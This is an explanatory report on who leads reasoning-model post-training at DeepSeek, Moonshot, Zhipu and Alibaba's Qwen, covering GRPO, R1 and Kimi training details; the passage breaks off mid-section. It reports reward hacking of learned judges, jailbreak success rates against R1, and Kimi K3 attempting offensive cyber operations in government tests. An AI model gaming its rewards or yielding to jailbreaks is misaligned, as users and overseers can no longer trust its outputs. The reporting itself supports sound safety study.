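# Who leads reasoning-model and post-training work at Chinese AI labs since DeepSeek-R1

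## How DeepSeek-R1 was trained and who led the work

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025. OpenAI had shown the first prominent reasoning model, o1, four months earlier but did not publish its training method. DeepSeek published both the model and an account of how it was trained. Soon afterwards, ARC Prize (2025), which runs a benchmark of puzzles meant to be unsolvable by memorisation, reported that R1 and the low-compute version of o1 both scored around 15 to 20%, compared with 5% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without the long reasoning.

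Five labs have done much of China's best-known work on reasoning models. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, in 2023. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models and released a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1. Zhipu, a Beijing company that came out of Tsinghua University, makes the GLM models. The Qwen team at Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, builds the models of the same name. Seed is the AI research division of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

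The labs all build a model in two phases. In pre-training, the first and largest, the model learns to predict text. Post-training is everything the lab does afterwards to shape how the model reasons, follows instructions and behaves. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) shows how much post-training can matter. It compares two models that DeepSeek post-trained differently from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, solves 39.2% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school students, while R1 solves 79.8%. Their ratings on the programming site Codeforces are 1,134 and 2,029. Since the two models share their pre-training, the difference comes from post-training, which is why it became worth knowing who leads that work.

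### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), covers two models, an experiment called R1-Zero and a product called R1. The peer-reviewed version, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), appeared in *Nature* that September and covers both models too.

Post-training usually began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples. Reinforcement learning (RL) followed, in which the model's answers are scored and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For R1-Zero, the team skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied RL directly to the base model because they hypothesised that human solutions limit what a model will try. In the prompt, they asked only for a reasoning process followed by an answer, each inside its own tags.

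The score was a verifiable reward, meaning it came from an automatic check. A math answer earned 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not, and a compiler ran code against test cases. A second reward, weighted equally, went to answers that used the tags properly. The team chose not to have another neural network judge the reasoning, because in large-scale RL a model tends to find and exploit flaws in such a judge, which researchers call reward hacking.

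DeepSeek turned these scores into training with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the model produces a group of answers, and GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group. The result is the answer's "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model gives eight answers to one question, two of them correct and all with the tags in order. The format reward is the same for all eight, so it cancels when the mean is subtracted, leaving only the accuracy rewards of 1 or 0. These have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation (dividing by eight, not seven) of about 0.433. Each correct answer therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes the two correct answers more probable and the six wrong ones less so.

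More generally, if a share p of the group is correct, each correct answer gets √((1−p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1−p)). DeepSeek used groups of sixteen, so a single correct answer gets about +3.87, while each of fifteen correct answers gets only about +0.26. If the answers are all right or all wrong, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from that question.

GRPO uses two methods to keep updates from changing the model too much. It compares the new probability of an answer with its probability before the update, and stops rewarding an increase beyond a set ratio. It also adds a small penalty when the model drifts from a reference copy, which DeepSeek refreshed every 400 steps.

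R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions and 512 answers. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point, it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often in its reasoning. The team called this an "aha moment" for both the model and themselves.

GRPO contributed less to this than its fame suggests. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer will score while the model is still writing it. This is difficult when the model may reverse its reasoning halfway through a long answer. GRPO saves memory and computing by omitting the second network. But in DeepSeek's own test on mathematics problems, PPO did much worse than GRPO with one setting at its usual value and nearly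 as well once the team tuned that setting. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, reproduced R1-Zero's growth in both scores and answer length with plain PPO.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) also traces biases in GRPO to two terms in its formula, the division by the standard deviation and, in the original version, an adjustment for answer length. Removing both stopped wrong answers from getting steadily longer. Some of what looked like deeper thought in models trained this way may therefore have been a side effect of the formula.

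R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of reasoning and was weak at writing and general questions. So DeepSeek went back to the base model and alternated fine-tuning with RL. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for each stage, including three intermediate versions labelled Dev1 to Dev3. AlpacaEval, in the last column, measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to everyday requests over those of a baseline.

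| Model | Last training step | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL alone | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | RL on reasoning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, reasoning and other | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | RL on reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness | 79.8% | 87.6% |

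The first round of fine-tuning lowered R1's mathematics score by almost 19 points, and the later stages restored it. The final stage improved mathematics only slightly but greatly improved how much people would like the answers. Because helpfulness can't be checked automatically, this stage also needed neural networks to score replies, which the team had avoided in R1-Zero. DeepSeek used those networks only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that using them for more steps led to reward hacking.

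R1-Zero learned to reason without human examples, a description often wrongly applied to R1. For R1's first training stage, human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more of it following their examples, and people checked the output again. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, meaning it trained them on R1's outputs.

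### What counts as evidence of leadership

A technical report often ends with a list of contributors, which is usually the best place for an outsider to start. The company publishes the list under its own name, and anyone can check it. It shows who took part and sometimes what they did. It is much weaker evidence of who made the decisions, and the order of names may mean nothing.

Job titles show rank more directly, but they tend to be scattered across sources and go out of date without notice. In an interview, a named person is accountable for what is said, but people are seldom the best judges of their own share in a group's work. Press reports from unnamed sources are often the first account of a departure or reorganisation, and sometimes the only one. Readers cannot check them, so they are best treated as tentative until the company, the person or a later contributor list confirms them.

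In *My former PhD student Junxiao Song pushing the limits with DeepSeek*, published eleven days after R1's release, Palomar (2025) called Song a principal researcher at the company and the person who proposed GRPO. As Song's former supervisor, Palomar is not a neutral source, but DeepSeek's revised report of January 2026 also credited Song with proposing GRPO. The method had first appeared in a 2024 DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath*, whose first author is Zhihong Shao, so relying on author order would have credited the wrong researcher.

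### Daya Guo and the other core contributors

News reports have made the same inference about R1, calling Daya Guo, whom ByteDance has since hired, the model's "first author" or its lead. Guo's name does come first, and academics conventionally cite the *Nature* paper as "Guo et al." But DeepSeek listed 18 core contributors, followed by a much longer list of contributors, and ordered each list alphabetically by given name, so "Daya" comes before "Dejian" and "Haowei". A Japanese press notice from Nature Asia attributes the paper to "Zhen Zhang and colleagues", but Zhang is simply the last name in the second list.

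The revised *DeepSeek-R1* has something far more useful than an order of names, a paragraph on what each of the 18 did.

| Work | Core contributors credited |
|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo, equally |
| GRPO | Junxiao Song proposed it; Peiyi Wang and Runxin Xu refined it |
| Looser limit on the size of GRPO's updates | Zhibin Gou, with Zhihong Shao and Junxiao Song |
| Code tasks | Qihao Zhu, Z.F. Wu, Dejian Yang |
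| Mathematics tasks | Zhihong Shao, Zhibin Gou, Junxiao Song |
| Other reasoning and general tasks | Peiyi Wang, Ruoyu Zhang, Runxin Xu, Yu Wu |
| Data labelling | Zhuoshu Li, Yu Wu |
| Software for large-scale RL | Xiao Bi, Xingkai Yu, Shirong Ma, Xiaokang Zhang, Haowei Zhang, Ziyi Gao |
| Oversight of the final training phase | Zhibin Gou, Daya Guo, Ruoyu Zhang |
| Smaller distilled models | Zhibin Gou |

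On this evidence, Guo can fairly be called a co-creator of R1-Zero, but not the lead of R1. Guo and Peiyi Wang showed that rewarding only correct results was enough to produce long chains of reasoning, and according to the report, their work "laid the foundation for R1". Guo also worked on keeping RL stable in models of V3's type and was one of three people overseeing the final training. However, the paragraph names no overall lead, Wang has an equal claim to the central result, and Gou is named in more parts of the project than Guo.

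Liang Wenfeng (Wenfeng Liang in the papers, which put the given name first) is in the list's second tier, among people whose individual work the report does not describe. Yet Liang founded the company and is the *Nature* paper's corresponding author, who answers for it to the journal and its readers, so the tiers evidently reflect work on the project rather than authority over it. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, call the 18 "a carefully curated leadership tier", which goes a little further than the label "core contributors" does. They have stronger grounds for singling out Guo, Dejian Yang, Qihao Zhu and Zhihong Shao, who were the only core contributors to an earlier DeepSeek paper, were core contributors again on R1, and worked on all five of the company's main papers up to February 2025.

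Zegart and Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, counted 223 contributors to those five papers. They called the 31 who had worked on all five the "Key Team". A June update (Hoover Institution, 2026) added the reports on two later models, V3.2 and V4. The total number of authors had grown to 356, under a stricter rule for inclusion, while the number who had worked on every paper was still 31.

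DeepSeek's core team has stayed remarkably steady given that rivals want to hire its staff, but a name on a paper does not prove that the person still works there. DeepSeek's V4 report marks ten of its nearly 300 contributors as former employees, according to KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures*, published on 29 April 2026. That low share, between 3 and 4%, excludes people who left before work on V4 began and counts a data annotator the same as a creator of R1-Zero. KrASIA also counted at least five key researchers who had left since the second half of 2025 for Tencent, Xiaomi, ByteDance and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai.

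The Hoover figures on where these researchers trained call for more caution. Zegart and Johnston report in the update that 145 of the 271 authors with known affiliations have spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. They traced careers using OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, and some people with the same name seem to have been confused with each other. For example, they put Peiyi Wang among the researchers who moved to the United States and stayed, but the *Nature* paper lists only DeepSeek's Hangzhou address for Wang. The count of 31 does not depend on this tracing, because it uses only the names on the papers.

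### Stated views and the safety evaluation

Liang gave the fullest account of his aims before R1 existed, in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. He said DeepSeek's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He thought it might take two, five or ten years but would come within our lifetimes. He called mathematics and code a natural testing ground for AGI because, like Go, they are closed systems in which answers can be checked, so a model might reach high intelligence by learning on its own. R1-Zero put that idea into practice half a year later.

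Liang defended open source in the same interview, arguing that secrecy gives a company only a temporary lead when the technology is changing fast. He considered a team that keeps learning to be the lasting asset, and thought publishing helps attract such people. He said DeepSeek would not turn to closed models. He said this when DeepSeek was still little known abroad, and it is not evidence of what he thinks in 2026.

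Chen Deli, a senior researcher listed as Deli Chen in the second tier of contributors to the R1 paper, told the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that he was very positive about AI technology but negative about its likely effect on society, Reuters reported. He expected people to start losing their jobs to AI within five to ten years. He said AI might take over the rest of human work within ten to twenty years, which would put society under enormous strain, and he wanted technology companies to defend the public when that happened. His remarks do not amount to company policy.

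DeepSeek's published safety work deals with another matter, the content of a model's answers. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that, in response to peer reviewers, the team toned down its humanlike descriptions of the model and clarified details of its training data and safety. The resulting safety evaluation takes up a long section of the *Nature* supplement.

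The team wrote 1,120 test questions, half in Chinese and half in English, on discrimination, crime, harm to people and ethics. GPT-4o graded the answers, and in a sample its grades matched human ones more than 95% of the time. The team tested R1 with and without the filter DeepSeek uses in its service, which looks for keywords and sends suspicious conversations to DeepSeek-V3 for review. They also tested the questions with jailbreaks added, drawn from a collection of 2,232 instructions designed to get around a model's safety training.

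| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

In the main text of the paper, Guo and colleagues rate R1's inherent safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is about right for plain questions, but under jailbreaks, R1 without the filter gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. It was also much easier to jailbreak than V3. The two DeepSeek models share a base, so the cause entered during post-training, though the supplement does not isolate it. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, R1 without the filter scored 35 out of 100 for safety when graders saw its reasoning and 58 when they did not, which suggests that the visible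 chain of thought was part of the problem. DeepSeek attributes R1's low HarmBench score largely to copyright-related requests, such as those for song lyrics.

The filter works, but with it the service refuses 87.3% of the jailbroken questions. The filter is part of DeepSeek's service, not the model, so anyone can download R1 and run it without one. DeepSeek acknowledges this and advises developers to add a similar filter. None of the tests measures whether the model would deceive its developers or resist their control. The paragraph on the core contributors doesn't list anyone as responsible for safety. The training data on harmlessness came under "general tasks", which Peiyi Wang, Ruoyu Zhang, Runxin Xu and Yu Wu led along with other reasoning work.

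## Moonshot and Zhipu: the founders and their reinforcement-learning leads

The founders of Moonshot AI and Zhipu, Yang Zhilin and Tang Jie, still give technical talks about their labs' models, and both have argued in public for building AGI. It is harder to find out who ran reinforcement learning under them.

### Yang Zhilin, Wu Yuxin and Flood Sung

Yang, Moonshot's chief executive, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and co-wrote Transformer-XL and XLNet, two well-known language-model papers from 2019. He founded Moonshot in 2023 with colleagues including Wu Yuxin and Zhou Xinyu. Wu had worked at Facebook's AI research lab and at Google, mostly on computer vision. He also had some experience with RL, and he and Yuandong Tian trained an agent that won a track of a 2016 competition to play the video game Doom.

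Flood Sung has the clearest claim to have led RL at Moonshot. On his personal website, he lists his position there from 2023 to 2025 as "Member of Technical Staff & RL Lead". He says he led the RL research team and the development of Kimi k1.5, Moonshot's first major reasoning model, which works with both images and text.

Moonshot's technical report on k1.5 can't confirm Sung's claim to have been RL lead. Like DeepSeek's, it lists authors alphabetically by given name, which puts Sung near the start and Wu and Yang near the end, but it has no paragraph on what each person did. Sung submitted the paper to a preprint server two days after the model's release, which suggests he was close to the centre of the project, but any member of the team could have done that. His website, which calls him an "AGI Architect", is also self-promotional. The claim is plausible and specific, but it is still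 his own account.

Sung also wrote an essay in January 2025 for Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, about how k1.5 was developed. He recalled that Zhou had shown more than a year earlier how much a long chain of thought could help. Zhou had trained a very small model on long arithmetic problems with every step written out, and it learned to calculate with numbers dozens of digits long. Moonshot nevertheless focused on models that could read long documents, because long outputs were slower and more expensive than long inputs. After OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, the team decided that performance mattered more than cost.

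Sung left Moonshot in 2025 and is now founder and chief executive of XVI Robotics, which develops control systems for humanoid robots. He still describes AGI as "within reach" and expects it to come from applying RL to more complex tasks. It is unclear who took over his work at Moonshot.

### How Moonshot trained k1.5

A model's context window is the amount of text it can handle at once, measured in tokens, or word fragments. A reasoning model's chain of thought has to fit inside the window, which limits how long the model can think. Some researchers had expected strong reasoning to need a separate search program to explore a tree of possible steps while another network judged each one. Moonshot's team thought that a model with enough room could search by itself, by trying an approach in writing, noticing a mistake and going back. They extended the window to 128,000 tokens for RL and found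 that scores rose as answers grew longer.

Unlike R1-Zero, k1.5 began with fine-tuning on a small set of checked reasoning examples, followed by RL. As in DeepSeek's GRPO, training compared each answer's reward with its group's average, but it left out the division by the standard deviation, one of two terms that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* later blamed for bias. A penalty also kept the model from moving too far from its previous version.

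Moonshot also left out two networks that other researchers often used: a process reward model, which grades each step of the reasoning, and a value network, the part of PPO that scores unfinished answers. DeepSeek did without a value network too. The Moonshot team objected that an accurate value network would penalize a wrong turn as soon as the model took it, even if the model later corrected the error. They wanted the model to learn to recover from mistakes, so they rewarded only the result.

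Moonshot's team did use a neural network to check final answers in mathematics, because the same answer can be written in many ways. A network that reasoned before judging each answer was right in 98.5% of the team's manual spot checks, compared with 84.4% for one that gave a score directly. The network was more flexible than the fixed rules DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, but more vulnerable to reward hacking.

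Rewarding only results had a side effect that Moonshot called overthinking: answers became much longer than they needed to be. The team added a length reward. For each answer i in a group, they first calculated

λ_i = 0.5 − (length of i − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length)

A correct answer received λ_i as its length reward. A wrong answer received the lower of λ_i and zero. If all the answers were the same length, the length reward was zero.

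Suppose a group's answers range from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens. A correct answer gets +0.5 at 2,000 tokens, 0 at 6,000 and −0.5 at 10,000. A wrong answer also gets −0.5 at 10,000 tokens, but it gets 0 at 2,000 because the model should not be rewarded for a short wrong answer. The team multiplied this score by a weight and added it to the main reward. Because the penalty could slow learning early on, they introduced it later in training.

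Long answers also made training inefficient. In ordinary RL, the model finishes a whole batch of answers before training updates it, so one very long answer can leave many processors idle. Moonshot addressed this with partial rollouts, which capped how much of an answer the model could write in one round. The team saved anything unfinished, and the updated model continued it in the next round without regenerating the saved text.

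In January 2025 the long-reasoning version of K1.5 scored 77.5% on the 2024 AIME, about two points below R1, and 96.2% on MATH-500. The team also used it to improve a version that gives short answers, which scored 60.8% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. K1.5 attracted far less attention than R1, probably because Moonshot did not release its weights.

The current Kimi model is K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot introduced in October 2026. It descends from Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model announced in July. Moonshot acknowledged in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 trailed the strongest American models overall. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more computing power used for post-training, including RL across hundreds of kinds of task. K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, 11 points more than its predecessor, according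 to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot gained those points without pre-training a new model, which makes the RL lead's job more important than it was in Sung's time.

### Tang Jie, Zhang Peng and the bet on coding

Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, is a computer science professor at Tsinghua. He spent years on AMiner, a search system for academic papers, before his group turned to language models. Zhipu grew out of that group in 2019 and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhang Peng is its chief executive.

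Zhipu's technical reports give a better clue to who led the work than Moonshot's do. The report on GLM-4.5, which Zhipu released in July 2025, lists core contributors mostly in alphabetical order by given name. Xin Lv, Qinkai Zheng and Zhenyu Hou appear near the front, out of order, most likely because they led the project. Aohan Zeng is listed before them. Alphabetical order would put Zeng first anyway, but Zeng was also first author of the report on GLM-130B, Zhipu's large model of 2022.

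Of the four, Hou has the best-documented record in RL. Hou was first author of *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), on training Zhipu's earlier models with human preferences, and *T1* (2025), on using RL to improve reasoning. These papers are good evidence of expertise and some evidence of leadership, but they do not show how Zhipu divides authority among the four.

Tang has said more about the company's strategy than about its staff. He discussed strategy at AGI-Next, a summit that Zhipu and Tsinghua held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. Yang also spoke, as did Junyang Lin of Alibaba's Qwen team and Yao Shunyu of Tencent. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) has an abridged English translation.

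DeepSeek-R1 forced Zhipu to choose a direction early in 2025. Tang thought R1 had largely ended the contest to build a better chatbot, according to 36Kr's *智谱创始人唐杰发内部信* (2026), a report on a letter he later sent to staff. The company debated what to do next, and Tang described two options at the summit. One was coding and agents (models that use tools to act over many steps), and the other was systems that help with research and write long reports. Zhipu put coding and reasoning first without giving up the other direction entirely.

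When users asked GLM-4.5 to make a version of the game Plants vs. Zombies from a single prompt, Tang said, the result was full of bugs. Zhipu responded by collecting many programming environments, using them for RL with verifiable rewards, and doing more fine-tuning. This seems to have helped the company commercially. 36Kr reported that annualised revenue from Zhipu's model service had reached 1.7 billion yuan by March 2026, about sixty times the figure a year before.

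### From GLM-4.5 to GLM-5

Training a model on one skill can make it worse at another. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes how Zhipu dealt with this by first training separate expert models for reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation. Zhipu fine-tuned each expert on a small set of examples with long chains of thought, then trained it with RL in its own field.

The team then distilled the experts into a single model. They generated millions of samples from the experts, removed answers that were repetitive, cut short or wrong, and fine-tuned the base model on the rest. Only some samples included a full chain of reasoning, so the merged model learned to answer with or without one. A final round of RL improved its general behaviour, such as how well it followed instructions.

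When the team discarded the half of the prompts that had produced the shortest responses, math and science scores rose by 2 to 4%. The short responses presumably came from easy questions, from which the model had little left to learn. Producing four responses to each remaining prompt added another 1 to 2%.

For agent tasks, the team alternated between RL and distillation. Once RL had improved an agent, they fine-tuned a model on its answers and started RL again from that better model. GLM-4.5 scored 91.0% on the 2024 AIME and 64.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs.

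GLM-5, released in February 2026, is twice as large, and the team changed the order of its training. They applied RL to reasoning first, then to agent tasks and finally to general behaviour (*GLM-5*, 2026). To keep later stages from erasing what the model had learned earlier, they used a method they call on-policy cross-stage distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and learns to match how versions from earlier stages would have written them.

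The other main change was to separate generating answers from training. Zhipu had the same problem as Moonshot had with k1.5, but worse, because an agent may spend minutes or hours running code and waiting for results. Suppose most tasks in a batch take five minutes and one takes an hour. If training has to wait for the whole batch, most of the processors sit idle for 55 minutes. In GLM-5's asynchronous system, one set of processors keeps producing answers while another trains on those already finished.

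The drawback is that some answers come from an out-of-date version of the model. RL works best when a model learns from what it would do now, and an answer that took an hour may reflect the model as it was several updates ago. Zhipu therefore had to develop new RL algorithms for its agents as well as new software. Much of that software is built on slime, an RL framework that Zhipu has published. The framework's suggested citation lists Zilin Zhu, Chengxing Xie and Xin Lv. Lv is the only one of the likely GLM-4.5 leads whom Zhipu credits with the framework.

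Zhipu has since updated the GLM-5 series several times. GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, kept GLM-5.2's base model and improved mainly through more post-training, according to TMTPost's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？*. The newest version, GLM-5.4, can also process images and has a million-token context window, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (November 2026).

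### The founders on AGI

Tang warned against complacency in his AGI-Next talk. He said Chinese companies lead in open models, but the gap with the United States "might still be widening", because most American models are closed and so are left out of comparisons among open ones. His warning is more credible because it was awkward for the founder of a newly listed company to give.

Tang also told the summit's panel that more RL still helped but brought smaller gains than it had at first. He wanted labs to consider how much intelligence they were getting for their money and to look for new methods, such as models that keep learning after training. The later Kimi and GLM releases don't necessarily contradict him. Both companies improved their models by doing more post-training, but Tang was talking about the gain per unit of computing, which better scores alone don't show. Moonshot says that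 each increase in RL computing brings "stable, predictable returns", though those returns could still be shrinking.

Tang was also inclined to think that machine self-awareness was possible and worth exploring, though he said experts at the leading labs disagreed about whether it was possible. Much of what he meant was that a model should be able to explain why it produced something and what its goals were. He went further only briefly, saying that AI might one day be conscious. He presented self-awareness as the next stage, after memory and continual learning, in making machines think like people, rather than as a way to control them.

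Yang's talk was mostly about model design, but he ended with a reason for building AGI, quoting a conversation with Kimi, his company's chatbot. In ChinaTalk's summary, the argument was that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not stop progress. The argument covers what would be lost by stopping but leaves out the chance that continuing ends in disaster, which is what worries people who want a pause. It also gives no reason against going more slowly or testing more carefully, since a delay would not lower the limit.

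Reuters reported in September 2025 that Zhang Peng expected AI to surpass people in some respects by 2030 but thought full superintelligence by then was unlikely.

In a letter to staff on 11 July 2026, titled "The Giant Wave Has Arrived", Tang named three new priorities for Zhipu: long-running tasks, fully autonomous agents and systems that improve themselves. He also argued that AI security comes from openness rather than barriers, as Popa (2026) reported in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*. Tang had a commercial interest in the question, because the Chinese government was then considering limits on foreign access to the country's best open models. Openness does let outside researchers find a model's faults, but a company can't take back published weights if someone finds a dangerous fault.

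### Safety commitments and testing

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company was to define the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable and promise not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

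Zhipu does not appear to have kept this commitment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in a 2025 review. Zhipu was not among them and is not known to have published one since. Its report on GLM-4.5 does include a score of about 90% on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as ethics, crime and privacy. Such a test shows whether a model can recognise the safe answer, but not what an agent will do when it has tools and a long task to finish.

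Moonshot did not sign the Seoul commitments. Its k1.5 report has no section on safety testing. The July 2025 report on Kimi K2 has a short one. The team used automated attacks to try to draw harmful answers from K2 and several other open models. Like DeepSeek's evaluation of R1, the tests covered only the content of answers.

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in 2026 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. K3 was still well behind the best models. In 41 tasks involving V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, it never got V8 to run arbitrary code, while the most capable models in the comparison did so in an average of 20 tasks.

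For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from parts of training, including the RL environments, but kept general programming tasks. The company said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This aim is hard to reconcile with Tang's view that security comes from openness, since Moonshot is treating some abilities as too dangerous to publish.

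The restrictions had a modest measured effect. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without them, China Daily reported. Anyone who downloads the weights could also try to restore what Moonshot left out by training the model further. Still, the restrictions are the clearest case at either company of a safety concern changing how the post-training team does RL.

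## Alibaba's Qwen: Junyang Lin and the people who followed him

Qwen is part of a far larger company than Moonshot or Zhipu, and outsiders know more about who ran each part of Qwen. Its technical lead and its heads of post-training and coding all left between January and March 2026.

### Lin and his section heads

Junyang Lin came to AI from English literature and linguistics, and joined Alibaba's research institute, DAMO Academy, in 2019 (Dina, 2026, *The man who built Qwen has a new lab*). In 2025, aged 32, he became the youngest person at Alibaba to hold the rank of P10, one of its highest technical grades. He reported to Zhou Jingren, chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud and head of Tongyi Lab, the division that included Qwen.

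Sources disagree about when Lin took over. An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026) says he was appointed in late 2022, when Alibaba merged several research teams to form Tongyi Lab. That summary is weak evidence alone, because it gives two different years for his resignation, both wrong, but the Chinese commentary account 字母榜's *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026) also dates his appointment to late 2022. Against this, Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* (2026) names Zhou Chang as an earlier Qwen tech lead, and Willison (2026), in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, credits Lin with a key part in Qwen's open releases only from 2024.

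The accounts are consistent if Lin ran the Qwen project from late 2022 while Zhou Chang was the senior technical figure for Alibaba's large models. Lin would then have become the undisputed lead when Zhou Chang left for ByteDance. Caixin Global dates that departure to 2024, while Recode China AI dates it to early 2025.

Yu Bowen led Qwen's post-training and its Instruct models, which are tuned to follow instructions. Hui Binyuan led the coding models and handled the training of coding agents from start to finish. Both joined Alibaba in 2022 straight from university, according to Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead*, which translates the main Chinese reports.

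Lin was Qwen's public face, but insiders credited its open-source strategy to Zhou Jingren, according to Caixin Global's profile.

### From QwQ-32B to Qwen3

Alibaba's first strong answer to R1 was QwQ-32B, released in March 2025. It had 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, against R1's 671 billion, and scored 79.5% on the 2024 AIME, almost exactly the same as R1. (The gap in running costs was smaller than those totals suggest, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token.)

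The Qwen team started from a model that had already learned to write out its reasoning, then applied RL in two stages. The first stage covered only mathematics and code, with verifiable rewards, and scores in both kept rising as training went on.

The second stage trained general abilities, using rewards from a neural network that scored replies and from some rule-based checks. The team found that a small number of steps made the model better at following instructions, pleasing users and acting as an agent, with no significant loss in mathematics or code. DeepSeek had also added general rewards only late in R1's training.

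Qwen3 followed in April 2025. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of post-training for the largest models:

| Stage | Method | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cold start | Fine-tuning on long, checked chains of thought | Teach basic patterns of reasoning |
| 2. Reasoning RL | GRPO with verifiable rewards | Improve mathematics, code and logic |
| 3. Fusion | Fine-tuning on answers with and without reasoning | Let one model do both |
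| 4. General RL | RL on more than 20 kinds of task | Improve instruction following, style and tool use |

The team kept the first stage small to leave room for RL to improve the model. They threw out questions that an older Qwen model could answer without reasoning, and used QwQ-32B to write candidate solutions to the rest. They then removed solutions that had wrong answers, were repetitive or appeared to be guesswork.

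For the second stage they needed only 3,995 problems, which the model had not seen in the first stage and which were as hard as possible while still being learnable. Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest model, went from 70.1% to 85.1% on AIME in 170 steps. R1-Zero needed far more steps, but it began without any worked examples.

The third stage let users turn reasoning on or off in the prompt. As a side effect, the model could also answer from unfinished reasoning if the software cut it short and told it to answer, although the team had never trained it to do this. Users could therefore limit how much computing the model spent on a question.

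Over the last two stages of training, the 32-billion-parameter version's score fell from 83.8% to 81.4% on AIME but rose from 63.3% to 85.5% on an internal test of tool use. The team suspected that training on a wider range of tasks had weakened the model's specialised reasoning, and accepted the trade-off.

Most of the smaller Qwen3 models skipped the four stages and were instead trained to imitate larger ones, a method called distillation. For a lab with a strong large model, this was a better use of chips than running RL on every small one. The team compared the two methods on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through one round of distillation. RL raised its AIME score to 67.6% and used 17,920 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). On-policy distillation from a larger model, similar to the method Zhipu later used for GLM-5, raised the score to 74.4% and used 1,800 GPU-hours.

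### GSPO and the problem of collapsing models

The Qwen team used GRPO for Qwen3 but found that large models' performance could suddenly collapse during long RL runs. Going back to an earlier saved version and changing the settings often failed to rescue the run. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to the way GRPO weights individual tokens.

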